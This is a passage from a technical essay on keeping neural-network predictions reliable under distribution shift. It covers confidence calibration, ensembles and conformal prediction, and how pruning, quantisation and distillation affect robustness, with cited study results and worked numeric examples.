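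With a minimum distance $\tau$, their method amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region may take far too many examples. If familiar images varied independently in 20 ways, each spanning ten steps of length $\tau$, covering them all would take on the order of $10^{20}$ images.

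Real detectors do reasonably well with far fewer. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have helpful properties, and that practical methods may only have to handle average cases, while the theorems require success in the worst case. Nobody has yet identified which properties matter. A developer also cannot confirm from normal data alone that unfamiliar inputs will lie far from it, so choosing a detector still depends on guessing what those inputs will be.

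## Confidence estimates as the data drift, and the cost of ensembles

A developer can avoid guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like by estimating only how likely each answer is to be right. However, confidence estimates corrected on ordinary data may not stay accurate once the data drift, and the methods that remain most accurate usually take more computation.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

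In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that many later studies confirmed this. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) repeats a common explanation, that a network large enough to memorise its training examples can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its weights.

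Suppose a network with two classes gets every training example right, with the correct logit always 2 above the other. Its confidence is 0.88 and its average loss is 0.13. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the gap to 4, which raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing any answers. Training therefore favours the larger weights. But if the network is right on only 80% of new examples, with logit gaps of the same size, doubling the weights raises its average loss on them from 0.53 to 0.82, because the loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.1 to about 4.0.

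Temperature scaling corrects this with one number, $T$, which divides every logit:

$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(z/T).$$

A developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on labelled examples held back from training. In the example, the best value is about 2.9, which shrinks the gap from 4 to 1.39. This lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.80, which matches the share of answers that are right. Fitting $T$ takes one run over the held-out examples, and using it adds almost no computation.

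Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and a wrong answer stays wrong. With a temperature of 2, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. With three or more classes, scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 1, an image with logits of 3.8, 0 and 0 has slightly higher confidence than one with logits of 3, 0 and −10 (0.96 against 0.95), but at a temperature of 3 it has lower confidence (0.64 against 0.72). A system that abstains on its least confident answers may therefore abstain on a slightly different set of inputs after scaling.

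The method's weakness is that $T$ stays fixed. If fog lowers the network's accuracy from 80% to 60% but leaves the gap between the logits at 4, the corrected confidence is still 0.80, and the network is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities:

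$$p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_m).$$

All the networks fit the training data, so they mostly agree on inputs similar to it. On other inputs the data constrain them less and they may disagree, which lowers the average confidence. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05 because the third is confident of "dog", the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is the average, 0.62. An ensemble can still be confidently wrong if all its members have learned the same shortcut.

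Computation and storage grow in proportion to $M$ because each network needs its own training, stored weights and forward pass (one run from input to output). An ensemble of five ResNet-50s needs about 20 billion multiplications per image and about 500 megabytes of weights, compared with four billion and 100 megabytes for a single network. The passes are independent, so a system with five free processors can run them at the same time and add little latency. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the original work on deep ensembles found that five members clearly improved on one and that more than ten added little.

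Monte Carlo dropout needs only one set of weights. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated passes over the same image give different answers, which the system averages. This avoids the extra memory and training that an ensemble requires, but each averaged answer still takes several passes.

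### Confidence under rising corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on data that moved steadily further from the training data. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. They also tested a text classifier on newsgroup topics it had not learned, and an ad-click predictor after replacing a growing share of its input categories with random ones.

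The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, over the 80 corrupted versions of each image collection. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile. The Brier score, here summed over all classes, reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Passes per image | CIFAR-10 ECE, median / upper quartile | ImageNet ECE, median / upper quartile | ImageNet Brier score, median |
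|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 1, with the last layer repeated | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 128 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 10 | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.667 |

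Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as corruption grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble on the easiest quarter of the corruptions, with a lower-quartile error of 0.022 against 0.031. But its upper-quartile error was about eight times its lower-quartile error, compared with 3.5 times for the ensemble. A developer who compared the two only on mild corruption would have no reason to spend the extra compute on the ensemble.

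On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than a single network but had a worse Brier score, so a low expected calibration error (ECE) can accompany worse predictions. Dropout probably didn't need all 128 forward passes, since Ovadia and colleagues found little further gain on CIFAR-10 beyond about five passes or five ensemble members.

Ensembles were not the best method on every dataset. On the advertising data, the ensemble had a median ECE of 0.100, about the same as a single network (0.097), while dropout did better (0.085) and temperature scaling made calibration worse (0.113). Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, was the best method on strongly shifted handwritten digits but had the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems.

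They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten kinds of bacteria, then tested them on sequences from those ten and from 60 others that were not in the training data. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Newer networks start out underconfident

The networks in this experiment are now old. According to Hekler and colleagues, a 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues found that newer designs, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated and kept their calibration better under shift. This suggested that improving accuracy might be enough to solve the problem.

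Hekler and colleagues then tested three later networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found the opposite fault, underconfidence, on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older transformer.

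On corrupted images, the newer networks' calibration improved as the corruption got worse. This can happen without the networks recognising the corruption, because a shift tends to lower accuracy more than confidence. That widens the gap between the two for an overconfident network but can narrow it for an underconfident one. For example, if a shift lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 70% and its average confidence from 77% to 68%, the gap falls from nine points to two, even though the network is wrong more than twice as often.

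Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this protection. At the two strongest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and more elaborate corrections also worsened calibration. Tuning confidence on ordinary images can therefore make it less reliable on unusual ones.

The pattern may depend on training with huge numbers of similar pictures. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error rose with the error rate, as it usually does, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They tested only a few networks and did not separate the effects of design, data and training method.

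In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give broader evidence from natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from new places. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. In a further test, the researchers attributed this to the earlier training rather than the models' size. Ensembles of three also improved calibration on ordinary and shifted images, so ensembles are still useful with newer models.

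Correcting each ensemble member's temperature before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, but worse calibration on ordinary ones, than correcting the average. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated members starts out slightly underconfident, like ConvNeXt, which helps offset the overconfidence that shifted images cause.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

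Ensembles can share most of their weights. In a design known as BatchEnsemble, member $i$ replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with

$$W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and the vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$ belong to that member alone. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights and only 2,000 extra numbers per member, so ten members need 1.02 million numbers instead of ten million. The arithmetic hardly falls, because each member still needs its own pass, although a processor can handle the members together as a batch. The saving in memory may also reduce the benefit, since members with so much in common have less room to disagree.

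The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, uses one network and one pass. It limits how much each layer can distort its input, so that inputs far apart tend to stay apart in the network's features. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance $\sigma^2(x)$ grows with the distance from the training examples. A common approximation then shrinks the logits:

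$$\tilde z=\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\sigma^2(x)}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\pi}{8}.$$

This works like a temperature that rises with distance. For two classes whose logits differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 when the variance is zero and 0.79 when it is 20.

The limit on distortion matters because a last layer can use only the distances that the earlier layers preserve. Ovadia and colleagues put an ordinary Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network for CIFAR-10. It did no better than their other last-layer methods, which gave little or no improvement over a plain network on corrupted images. Preserving distances is not a complete solution, because a large distance between two images may reflect a difference in lighting rather than subject.

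The Laplace approximation needs no retraining. As Huang sets out, it treats the trained weights $\hat\theta$ as the centre of a Gaussian distribution whose spread depends on the curvature of the training loss:

$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})\approx\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta,\Sigma\big),\qquad \Sigma=\big(\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\big)^{-1}.$$

If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves from its trained value, the data determine that weight closely. A loss curvature of 100 gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives it a standard deviation of 1. The system then draws several sets of weights from the resulting distribution and averages their predictions. For a network with 25 million weights, the full curvature matrix would have more than 600 trillion entries, so developers use a simplified matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. Using only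 the last layer also avoids repeated passes through the rest of the network, but it ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

A Gaussian around one solution also covers a narrower range of solutions than an ensemble, whose members can end up at very different ones. These substitutes can reduce memory or computation, but a developer needs to test them on shifted data before assuming that they keep an ensemble's benefit.

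### One larger network instead

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times the parameters of one, so its advantage might come from size alone. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. On this view, disagreement between members gives no special benefit, and ensembles do better on shifted data because they are more accurate in general, as the straight-line relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy would predict.

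Ovadia and colleagues had tested whether size had this effect by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. This result only partly counters Abe and colleagues' claim, which is about networks as accurate as the ensemble, because the wider networks were less accurate than that. Doubling the filters also multiplies the arithmetic by about four, while the ensemble multiplies it by ten.

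A better reply is that an ensemble can be more practical than a larger network. A team can build an ensemble from models it already has, train the members separately and run them in parallel, while a larger network may not fit on one processor. If the team already uses the largest network it can train, an ensemble is one of the few ways left to improve. The objection does show that a fair test should compare an ensemble with a single network of equal accuracy or equal computation. But improving reliability with a larger network also takes more computation.

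### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees how often the system will be right. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any trained model and needs only held-out labelled examples.

Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time and has nine held-out images. The strangeness of an image is one minus the probability that the model gave its correct label. Sorted, the nine scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.21, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.85. In general, for $n$ examples and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

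$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil.$$

Here the rank is $0.8\times10=8$, so the threshold is 0.62, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.38. An image with probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for horse gets the set {cat}. One with 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 gets {cat, dog}.

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and in eight of them it does not exceed the threshold. This does not depend on the model's quality or the shape of the distribution. However, a poor model produces larger sets, and a set containing every label gives no information, even though it always includes the correct one.

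The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new examples is equally likely. Its guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. Huang points out that a system's prediction sets could contain the right answer for 99% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones. If one input in six is hard, the overall rate is still 91%.

A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. If fog pushes 40% of the correct labels' scores above the 0.62 cutoff, only 60% of the prediction sets contain the right answer, though the sets may look the same as before. No set can contain the right label for an image of a new class, so if such images make up a tenth of the inputs and nothing else changes, the share of sets containing the right answer falls from 80% to 72%.

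One remedy gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new data. If only the distribution of inputs has changed, from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, weighting each example by $q(x)/p(x)$ restores the guarantee. In practice the developer has to estimate this ratio, and weighting cannot help if the held-out images include nothing like the new ones.

Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the allowed miss rate after every answer:

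$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate must approach 10%. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, it lies within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 inputs, however the data change.

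This guarantee has two drawbacks. The system has to learn the correct answer soon after each prediction, which is easy for tomorrow's temperature but not for a diagnosis that takes months to confirm. It can also make many errors just after a sudden shift and compensate later with needlessly large sets, which doesn't help the people affected by the early errors.

### When better warnings harm ordinary confidence

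Several methods aim to lower the model's confidence before any shift occurs, which often makes it too low on ordinary inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to their tasks, to the images used for fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough to improve calibration under shift, even for medical scans. But the same temperature applies to every image, so one high enough for shifted images can be too high for ordinary ones. As a result, calibration on ordinary images sometimes became much worse. In ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on both shifted and ordinary images.

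*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a similar conflict in a method that blurs fine detail during training because networks often use it as a shortcut. The blurring can also remove information the network needs for ordinary images, leaving it underconfident. The proposed fix removes the part of each training step that would worsen calibration on ordinary images. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its training method had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both results come from the methods' own developers, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that some earlier methods designed for shift did not clearly beat simple ones on natural data.

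Huang examined this conflict with a CIFAR-100 classifier. Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss reduced the ECE by more than 20% for an ordinary network and by 50% for a Bayesian one, which averages over many possible weights. The penalty did not improve the detection of unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet. Training the network to have low confidence on outliers greatly improved detection but could make the network underconfident on familiar images.

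To offset the damage, Huang let the system abstain. A small additional network learns to reject inputs for which the system's confidence is likely to differ from its true chance of being right. These are not always the least confident answers. The network should accept an answer with a confidence of 0.55 if such answers are right 55% of the time, but reject one with a confidence of 0.95 if such answers are right only 70% of the time.

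When the system answered fewer than about half of the familiar inputs, the version with the calibration penalty, outlier training and abstention beat the version without the penalty on accuracy, calibration and detection. Huang also reports a 25% improvement in accuracy and a 20% lower ECE than a standard network. That comparison favors the new system, because the standard network had to answer every input, while the new one could skip the half on which its confidence was least reliable. Like outlier exposure, the method needs training outliers that resemble those it encounters later.

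The extra network that decides when to abstain takes very little computation, but the Bayesian network averages the outputs of 20 passes. Each pass takes about 0.34 billion operations, compared with 0.30 billion for the standard network, so an answer requires roughly 23 times as much arithmetic.

### Combining a standard model with a robust one

Methods that make a model robust to shift often lower its accuracy on ordinary data. Kumar and colleagues found that an ensemble of just two models can avoid this trade-off. One is a standard model, and the other is trained in a way that discourages shortcuts or preserves more of what it learned from broader data. The method adjusts each model's temperature on ordinary data and then averages their probabilities. The table shows average accuracy over 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from another continent or photographs in place of sketches.

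| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust model | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The correction stops an overconfident model from dominating the average. Suppose there are two classes, and the standard model gives 0.99 to the wrong one while the robust model gives 0.70 to the right one. The average favours the wrong class, with 0.645. If the correction lowers the standard model's confidence to 0.60, the right class wins with 0.55. Across the study's 14 datasets, calibrated ensembles were 74.7% accurate on shifted data, compared with 73.1% without the correction. Choosing the two models' weights to maximise ordinary accuracy gave only 72.1%, probably because relying on the standard model raises accuracy on ordinary data.

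The corrected models were still poorly calibrated after the shift, with an average ECE of 11.3% for the standard model and 6.8% for the robust one. But combining them improved accuracy, so confidence can help weigh one model against another even when it is inaccurate under shift.

The method works when the standard model's shortcut becomes weak or disappears, because that model then has little influence on the average. It works less well when the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, as it did in three of the 14 datasets. In one of these, waterbirds appear mainly against water in training but against land in the test. On the three datasets, the robust model was right about 83% of the time and the standard model 61%, and the reported averages imply about 75% for the ensemble. The chest drain example resembles these cases, so for untreated patients a hospital would do better to use the robust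 model alone, which also needs only half the computation.

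## Making a network faster: pruning, quantisation, early exits and cascades

Running one model instead of two cuts the computation in half, but a network that has to work on a phone or answer within milliseconds may need larger reductions. A developer can shrink the network by removing weights, storing them less precisely or training a smaller network to imitate it. Alternatively, the developer can keep the full network and run all of it only on inputs that seem to need it.

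### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero, since they tend to contribute least to the output. The developer then retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, and may repeat both steps several times.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lost in Pruning* that removing single weights speeds up a network much less than removing whole filters, the units that make up each layer of a convolutional network. Removing single weights leaves zeros scattered among the other weights, and ordinary processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, zeros included. A network that has lost 90% of its weights this way is therefore not ten times faster. Halving the filters in every layer halves both the inputs and the outputs of most layers, which cuts their arithmetic to about a quarter.

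Whole filters are harder to remove than individual weights, however. Liebenwein and colleagues could remove 85.8% of the individual weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet before its accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. They could remove only 13.7% of the weights by pruning whole filters.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ possible codes. In the common scheme that Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, set out, a weight $w$ becomes a code $q$, which the network reads as an approximate weight $\hat w$:

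$$q=\operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{round}(w/s)+z,\;0,\;2^b-1\big),\qquad \hat w=s(q-z).$$

Here $s$ is the step between neighbouring values and $z$ is the code for zero. With 3 bits, a step of 0.1 and $z=4$, the available values run from −0.4 to 0.3. A weight of 0.17 becomes 0.2, and one of 0.52 becomes 0.3 because it lies outside the range. A larger step would cover 0.52 but represent small weights less accurately, so developers divide the weights into groups and give each group its own step.

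Storing weights in fewer bits speeds up a network most when the processor spends most of its time reading them. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor typically reads all the weights for each token. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. On a chip that reads one trillion bytes per second, reading them takes 16 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 4 milliseconds at 4 bits, plus any time spent converting the weights back from 4 bits. The arithmetic takes only about 0.16 milliseconds per token if the chip performs 100 trillion operations per second.

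The gain can disappear on a busy server. If the chip generates text for 100 users at once, it reads the weights once for all of them, but the arithmetic time grows to 16 milliseconds. If the chip reads and computes at the same time, it then needs 16 milliseconds with either format, unless it also does the arithmetic in lower precision.

### Training a small network on a large one's outputs

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. For each training example, the student's loss is

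$$-\sum_k p_k^{\text{teacher}}\log p_k^{\text{student}}.$$

If a teacher network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for lorry, the student learns more than it would from the label "cat" alone, because the probabilities also show which classes look alike. The student is an ordinary small network, so it runs faster than the teacher on any processor, without special hardware for scattered zeros or low-precision numbers.

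A student's confidence may still be poorly calibrated, and Huang gives an example in which the teacher's calibration does not carry over. The loss also compares the two networks only on the training inputs, so they may give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

Huang proposes a correction based on conformal prediction. The developer uses held-out inputs to measure how far the student's probabilities usually are from the teacher's. For a new input, the system takes all the probabilities within that distance of the student's and combines them into one prediction. This range contains the teacher's probabilities with a chosen probability. This guarantee, too, requires new inputs to resemble the held-out ones.

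### Images that change label after compression

Compression can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while altering many individual answers. To measure this, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained groups of 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They pruned some groups gradually during training and quantised others afterwards. For every test image, they compared each group's most common label with that of the uncompressed networks. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

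| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images with a new label (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

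The smallest counts are weak evidence of harm. Hooker and colleagues treated a class as affected when a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would qualify by chance. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers barely changes a network, yet 2,019 images received a new label. Many of these were probably borderline images whose label could change with any new group of networks. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are too high to be explained this way.

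Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than heavy pruning. They mainly compare 8-bit numbers with 90% pruning, which removes a larger share of the network. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights to a quarter, so the closest pruning level is 70%. Even at 70%, pruning affected 372 classes, while 8-bit storage affected at most 144, so the conclusion holds at a similar saving.

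Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images to find out what kind changes label. About 44% of the images whose label changed required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. 59% of the images whose label changed contained several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Blur and similar faults were about equally common in both groups.

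Some of the label changes after compression are harmless. For a picture of a canoe and a paddle, a network can switch from one correct name to the other and be marked wrong. About 20% of the images whose predicted label changed had a wrong or inadequate official label, compared with 9% of the others. Uncompressed networks correctly classified only 40% of the images whose label changed. But Hooker and colleagues also found that less common attributes were overrepresented among the affected images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They suggest that a network uses much of its capacity for rare examples, which barely affect average accuracy.

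Pruning also reduced accuracy more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5% on ordinary images, 8% on images with changed brightness, and 40% on images with shot noise, a kind of graininess. Each figure is a proportion of the unpruned network's accuracy on the same kind of image, so a 40% fall would take a network from 30% accuracy to 18%.

### How much pruning is safe on corrupted images

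Liebenwein and colleagues measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. They did this on ordinary images and on corrupted ones, averaging over the corruptions. The first three networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10, and the last on ImageNet.

| Weights removable (%) | Singly, ordinary images | Singly, corrupted images | As filters, ordinary images | As filters, corrupted images |
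|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG-16 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN-16-8 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

A developer who tested VGG-16 only on ordinary images could remove 98% of its weights, far more than the limit for corrupted images. For some kinds of noise, almost none of ResNet-20's weights could be removed. But these limits allow accuracy to fall by only half a percentage point, which makes the difference look dramatic. In the ResNet-20 tests, corruption reduced the accuracy of pruned networks by about two to three percentage points more than it reduced the original's.

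Pruned networks also relied on much the same parts of an image as the networks they came from. Liebenwein and colleagues hid all but the 10% of pixels that best supported the original network's answer. Pruned versions could still classify the image confidently, but a separately trained network could not. So if the original network uses a shortcut, its pruned version probably will too.

Adding nine kinds of corruption to the training images recovered much of the loss. On average, ResNet-20 could again do without about 85% of its weights, although the limit was still much lower for some corruptions not used in training. The corruptions not used in training came from the same families as the nine, such as noise and blur, so the experiment gives little evidence about a wholly different shift. Liebenwein and colleagues recommend not pruning at all where unexpected shifts may occur.

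### Pruning methods that improved robustness

Pruning does not always reduce robustness. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, used six methods to remove between 50% and 95% of the weights from five kinds of network, then tested the pruned networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Removing weights once after training or gradually during training made the networks less robust, especially at high levels of pruning.

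The other methods come from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small ones that could learn the task on their own. One method trains the network fully, removes some weights, returns the rest to their values from early in training and trains again. A variant called learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained values but restarts the schedule that sets the size of each training step. Both moderately improved accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. The largest gains in robustness came from methods that leave the weights at their random starting values and only choose which ones to remove. Their accuracy on ordinary images was sometimes slightly lower.

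The choice of method helps explain the disagreement with Hooker and colleagues, who removed weights gradually, but does not fully explain the one with Liebenwein and colleagues. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and reran the full training schedule, which appears to be the same as learning-rate rewinding.

Differences in measurement may explain part of the remaining gap. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over all corruptions, so gains on some could hide losses on others, while Liebenwein and colleagues found a separate limit for each corruption. Network size probably matters too. The wide WRN-16-8 could lose almost as many single weights on corrupted images as on ordinary ones, and Diffenderfer and colleagues say their result requires a network with plenty of spare capacity. They also say it remains unclear why only some methods work. A developer therefore has to test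 the particular network and method on shifted data.

Small networks also make ensembles more practical. Diffenderfer and colleagues combined six pruned networks that together needed 54 megabytes, compared with 94 for the single network that held the previous record on corrupted CIFAR-10. The ensemble was 96.8% accurate on ordinary images and 92.8% on corrupted ones, compared with 94.9% and 92.2% for the single network.

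A selection step halved the ensemble's computation by running only the networks whose training images most resembled the incoming images in fine and coarse detail. But it selected networks for 100 images at a time, which would not suit a camera system that must process each frame as it arrives. Diffenderfer and colleagues add that achieving the memory savings in practice would require specialised hardware.

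### Quantised language models on altered text

Tests of quantised language models on mildly altered inputs have been more encouraging. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at 2 to 8 bits. The test used general-knowledge questions altered in 15 ways, including typing errors, slang, emojis and words in other languages. Four-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter model had accuracy close to the original model's.

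Ayadi and colleagues also used the AUROC to measure how well a model's uncertainty separated its wrong answers from its right ones. Accuracy rose with the total number of bits in a model, but the AUROC peaked for medium-sized models at 4 bits. They advise using a larger model at 4 bits instead of a smaller one at 16. For example, 16 billion parameters at 4 bits and 4 billion at 16 bits both take up 8 gigabytes.

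The second measure can improve because a model has become worse. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly, all with low uncertainty, and 20 wrongly, ten with high uncertainty and ten with low. Its AUROC is 0.75. If quantisation turns another 20 answers wrong, all with high uncertainty, accuracy falls to 60% but the AUROC rises to 0.88. The peak at 4 bits therefore does not by itself show that such models are safer. Typing errors are also a mild shift, since the questions still concern the same facts. Two members of the team are affiliated with Pruna AI, a model-compression company.

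Quantisation can also have effects that accuracy doesn't measure. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out that accuracy depends only on a model's top answer. If the probability of that answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5, accuracy may stay the same, but a system that abstains below 0.6 will now abstain.

Quantisation can introduce a dependence on particular data as well. Many methods choose the codes by running sample text, called calibration data, through the original model. If $X$ contains the $n$ inputs that reach a layer with weights $W$, these methods look for quantised weights $\hat W$ that minimise the reconstruction loss

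$$\frac1n\big\lVert \hat WX-WX\big\rVert^2.$$

Suppose a layer has two independent inputs with average squares of 1 and 0.01 on the sample text. One quantised version has errors of 0.01 and 0.2 in the two weights, and another has errors of 0.05 in both. The first has a loss of 0.0005 and the second about 0.0025, so the method chooses the first, even though the sample contains almost no information about the second weight. If the second input's average square rises to 1 on new text, the losses become 0.040 and 0.005, so the chosen version's loss is eight times the other's.

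Zhao and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they had quantised to 3 bits with a method called AWQ. They made 560 changes, each to a single layer, that reduced that layer's loss on the calibration text. Of these, 413 raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on other passages from the same collection. In a smaller test, 18 of 32 such changes raised perplexity even on the calibration text. A layer's loss is therefore an imperfect guide to the whole model's performance, even without a shift in the data.

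Zhao and colleagues give effect sizes on a different collection of text for only one example, and the effects were small. A further reduction in calibration loss raised perplexity on that text by 0.69%, while their own method, which allows for unfavourable changes in a layer's inputs, lowered it by 0.32%. The method takes extra computation once, before deployment, and does not slow the model.

A guarantee calibrated for one version of a model needs checking again after a change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight models on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. When the settings matched those used during calibration, the models' sets of answers contained the right one 90.6% of the time. When the settings differed, the average was 64.8%. The settings included both quantisation and the randomness of the model's output, so the fall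 cannot be attributed to quantisation alone.

### How early exits and cascades work

Compression makes the same saving on every input. A cascade instead varies the computation from one input to the next:

1. A small model computes its answer and its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns that answer.
3. Otherwise, the system escalates the input to a larger model and returns the larger model's answer.

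An early exit applies the same rule within one network. The developer attaches an extra classifier to an intermediate layer, and the network stops there if that classifier is confident enough. Otherwise, the later layers continue from the features already computed.

If the small model costs $c_{\text{small}}$ per input, the large one $c_{\text{large}}$, and the system escalates a share $r$ of inputs, the mean cost of a cascade is

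$$c_{\text{small}}+r\,c_{\text{large}}.$$

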